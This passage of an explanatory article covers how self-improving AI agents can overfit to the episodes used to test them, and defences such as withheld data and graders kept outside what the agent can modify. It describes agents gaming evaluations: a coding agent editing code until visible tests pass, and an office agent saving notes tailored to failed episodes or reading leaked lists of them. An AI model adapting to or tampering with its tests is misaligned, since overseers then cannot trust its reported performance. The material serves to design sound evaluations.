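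The 512 replays average out the random delays, but 16 episodes can't show how the rules perform on the rest of the network. The researchers acknowledge that the acceptance test uses the same 16 episodes that the language model learned from, and that the model sees the scores of its earlier attempts. A revision could therefore pass only because it suits those episodes. The gains on the unseen recordings suggest that this did little harm here, perhaps because the rules were simple and the model had at most five attempts per network.

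### When the agent adapts to the replay set

An agent with more attempts and more freedom could adapt much further. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) illustrates the general pattern with a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. The evidence that guides the changes is limited, and passing the tests gradually stops being a sign that the program works.

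Part of the problem is luck. Suppose the company tries 20 sets of notes on the same 1,000 episodes, and none is better than the others. With a 1% noise floor, the set with the fewest disclosures will look about 0.4 points safer than it is, a difference nearly as large as the office agent's entire change. Real learning can be just as misleading. If the agent finds out which episodes it failed, it may save a note such as "never forward the thread about the March invoice". The replay results improve, but the agent is no more careful with any other thread.

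The remedy is to withhold some episodes from every decision about what to change. Wu and colleagues did this with an image classifier, using separate pictures to train it, choose a change, confirm the change and run a final audit. Their first change passed easily. In 25,000 random draws from the confirmation pictures, the new model alone was right 3,941 times and the old model alone 954 times. The second change had scored 0.43 points higher on the pictures used to choose it, but the same counts on the confirmation pictures were 401 and 405, so they rejected it. The rejected model was 0.04 points better in the final audit than the one they kept, so failing the test didn't show that the change was harmful.

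The office agent handles new requests every day, so its company can withhold a new set of whole threads each month. The company shouldn't keep revising a rejected version and retesting it on the same set until it passes, because the set is then no longer withheld. Reporting only whether a version passed, without the scores or the failed episodes, makes it harder to adapt revisions to the test.

The agent must not be able to change the test. Wu and colleagues keep the grader, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget outside the part of the system that can modify itself. An office agent also reads the company's email, so staff should not email each other the list of failed episodes. The agent may find the list in a mailbox and save a note about it.
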